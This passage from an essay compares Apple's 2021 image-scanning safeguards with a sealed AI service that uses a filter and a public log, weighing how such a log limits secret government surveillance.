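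Apple offered similar protections in 2021. It promised to use only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had listed, to publish a hash of the list, and to ship the same list to every phone. Critics weren't satisfied, because a government could still change the law and make Apple change the rules. A government could do the same to an AI provider. A log can't prevent that, but it can make the change public, which matters much more in a country with free courts and newspapers.

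Apple's plan would have added a search to people's own phones, whereas AI providers already read every request on their servers to answer it, and this difference favours the providers. A government looking for a dissident can already order an ordinary provider to search for the name, and the provider wouldn't have to change an enclave or write anything in a public log. A sealed filter with a log would make secret surveillance harder than it is with an ordinary provider, but surveillance would still be easier than with a sealed AI service that has no filter. Companies already sell unfiltered private access to some open models, but they are unlikely to offer it for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.
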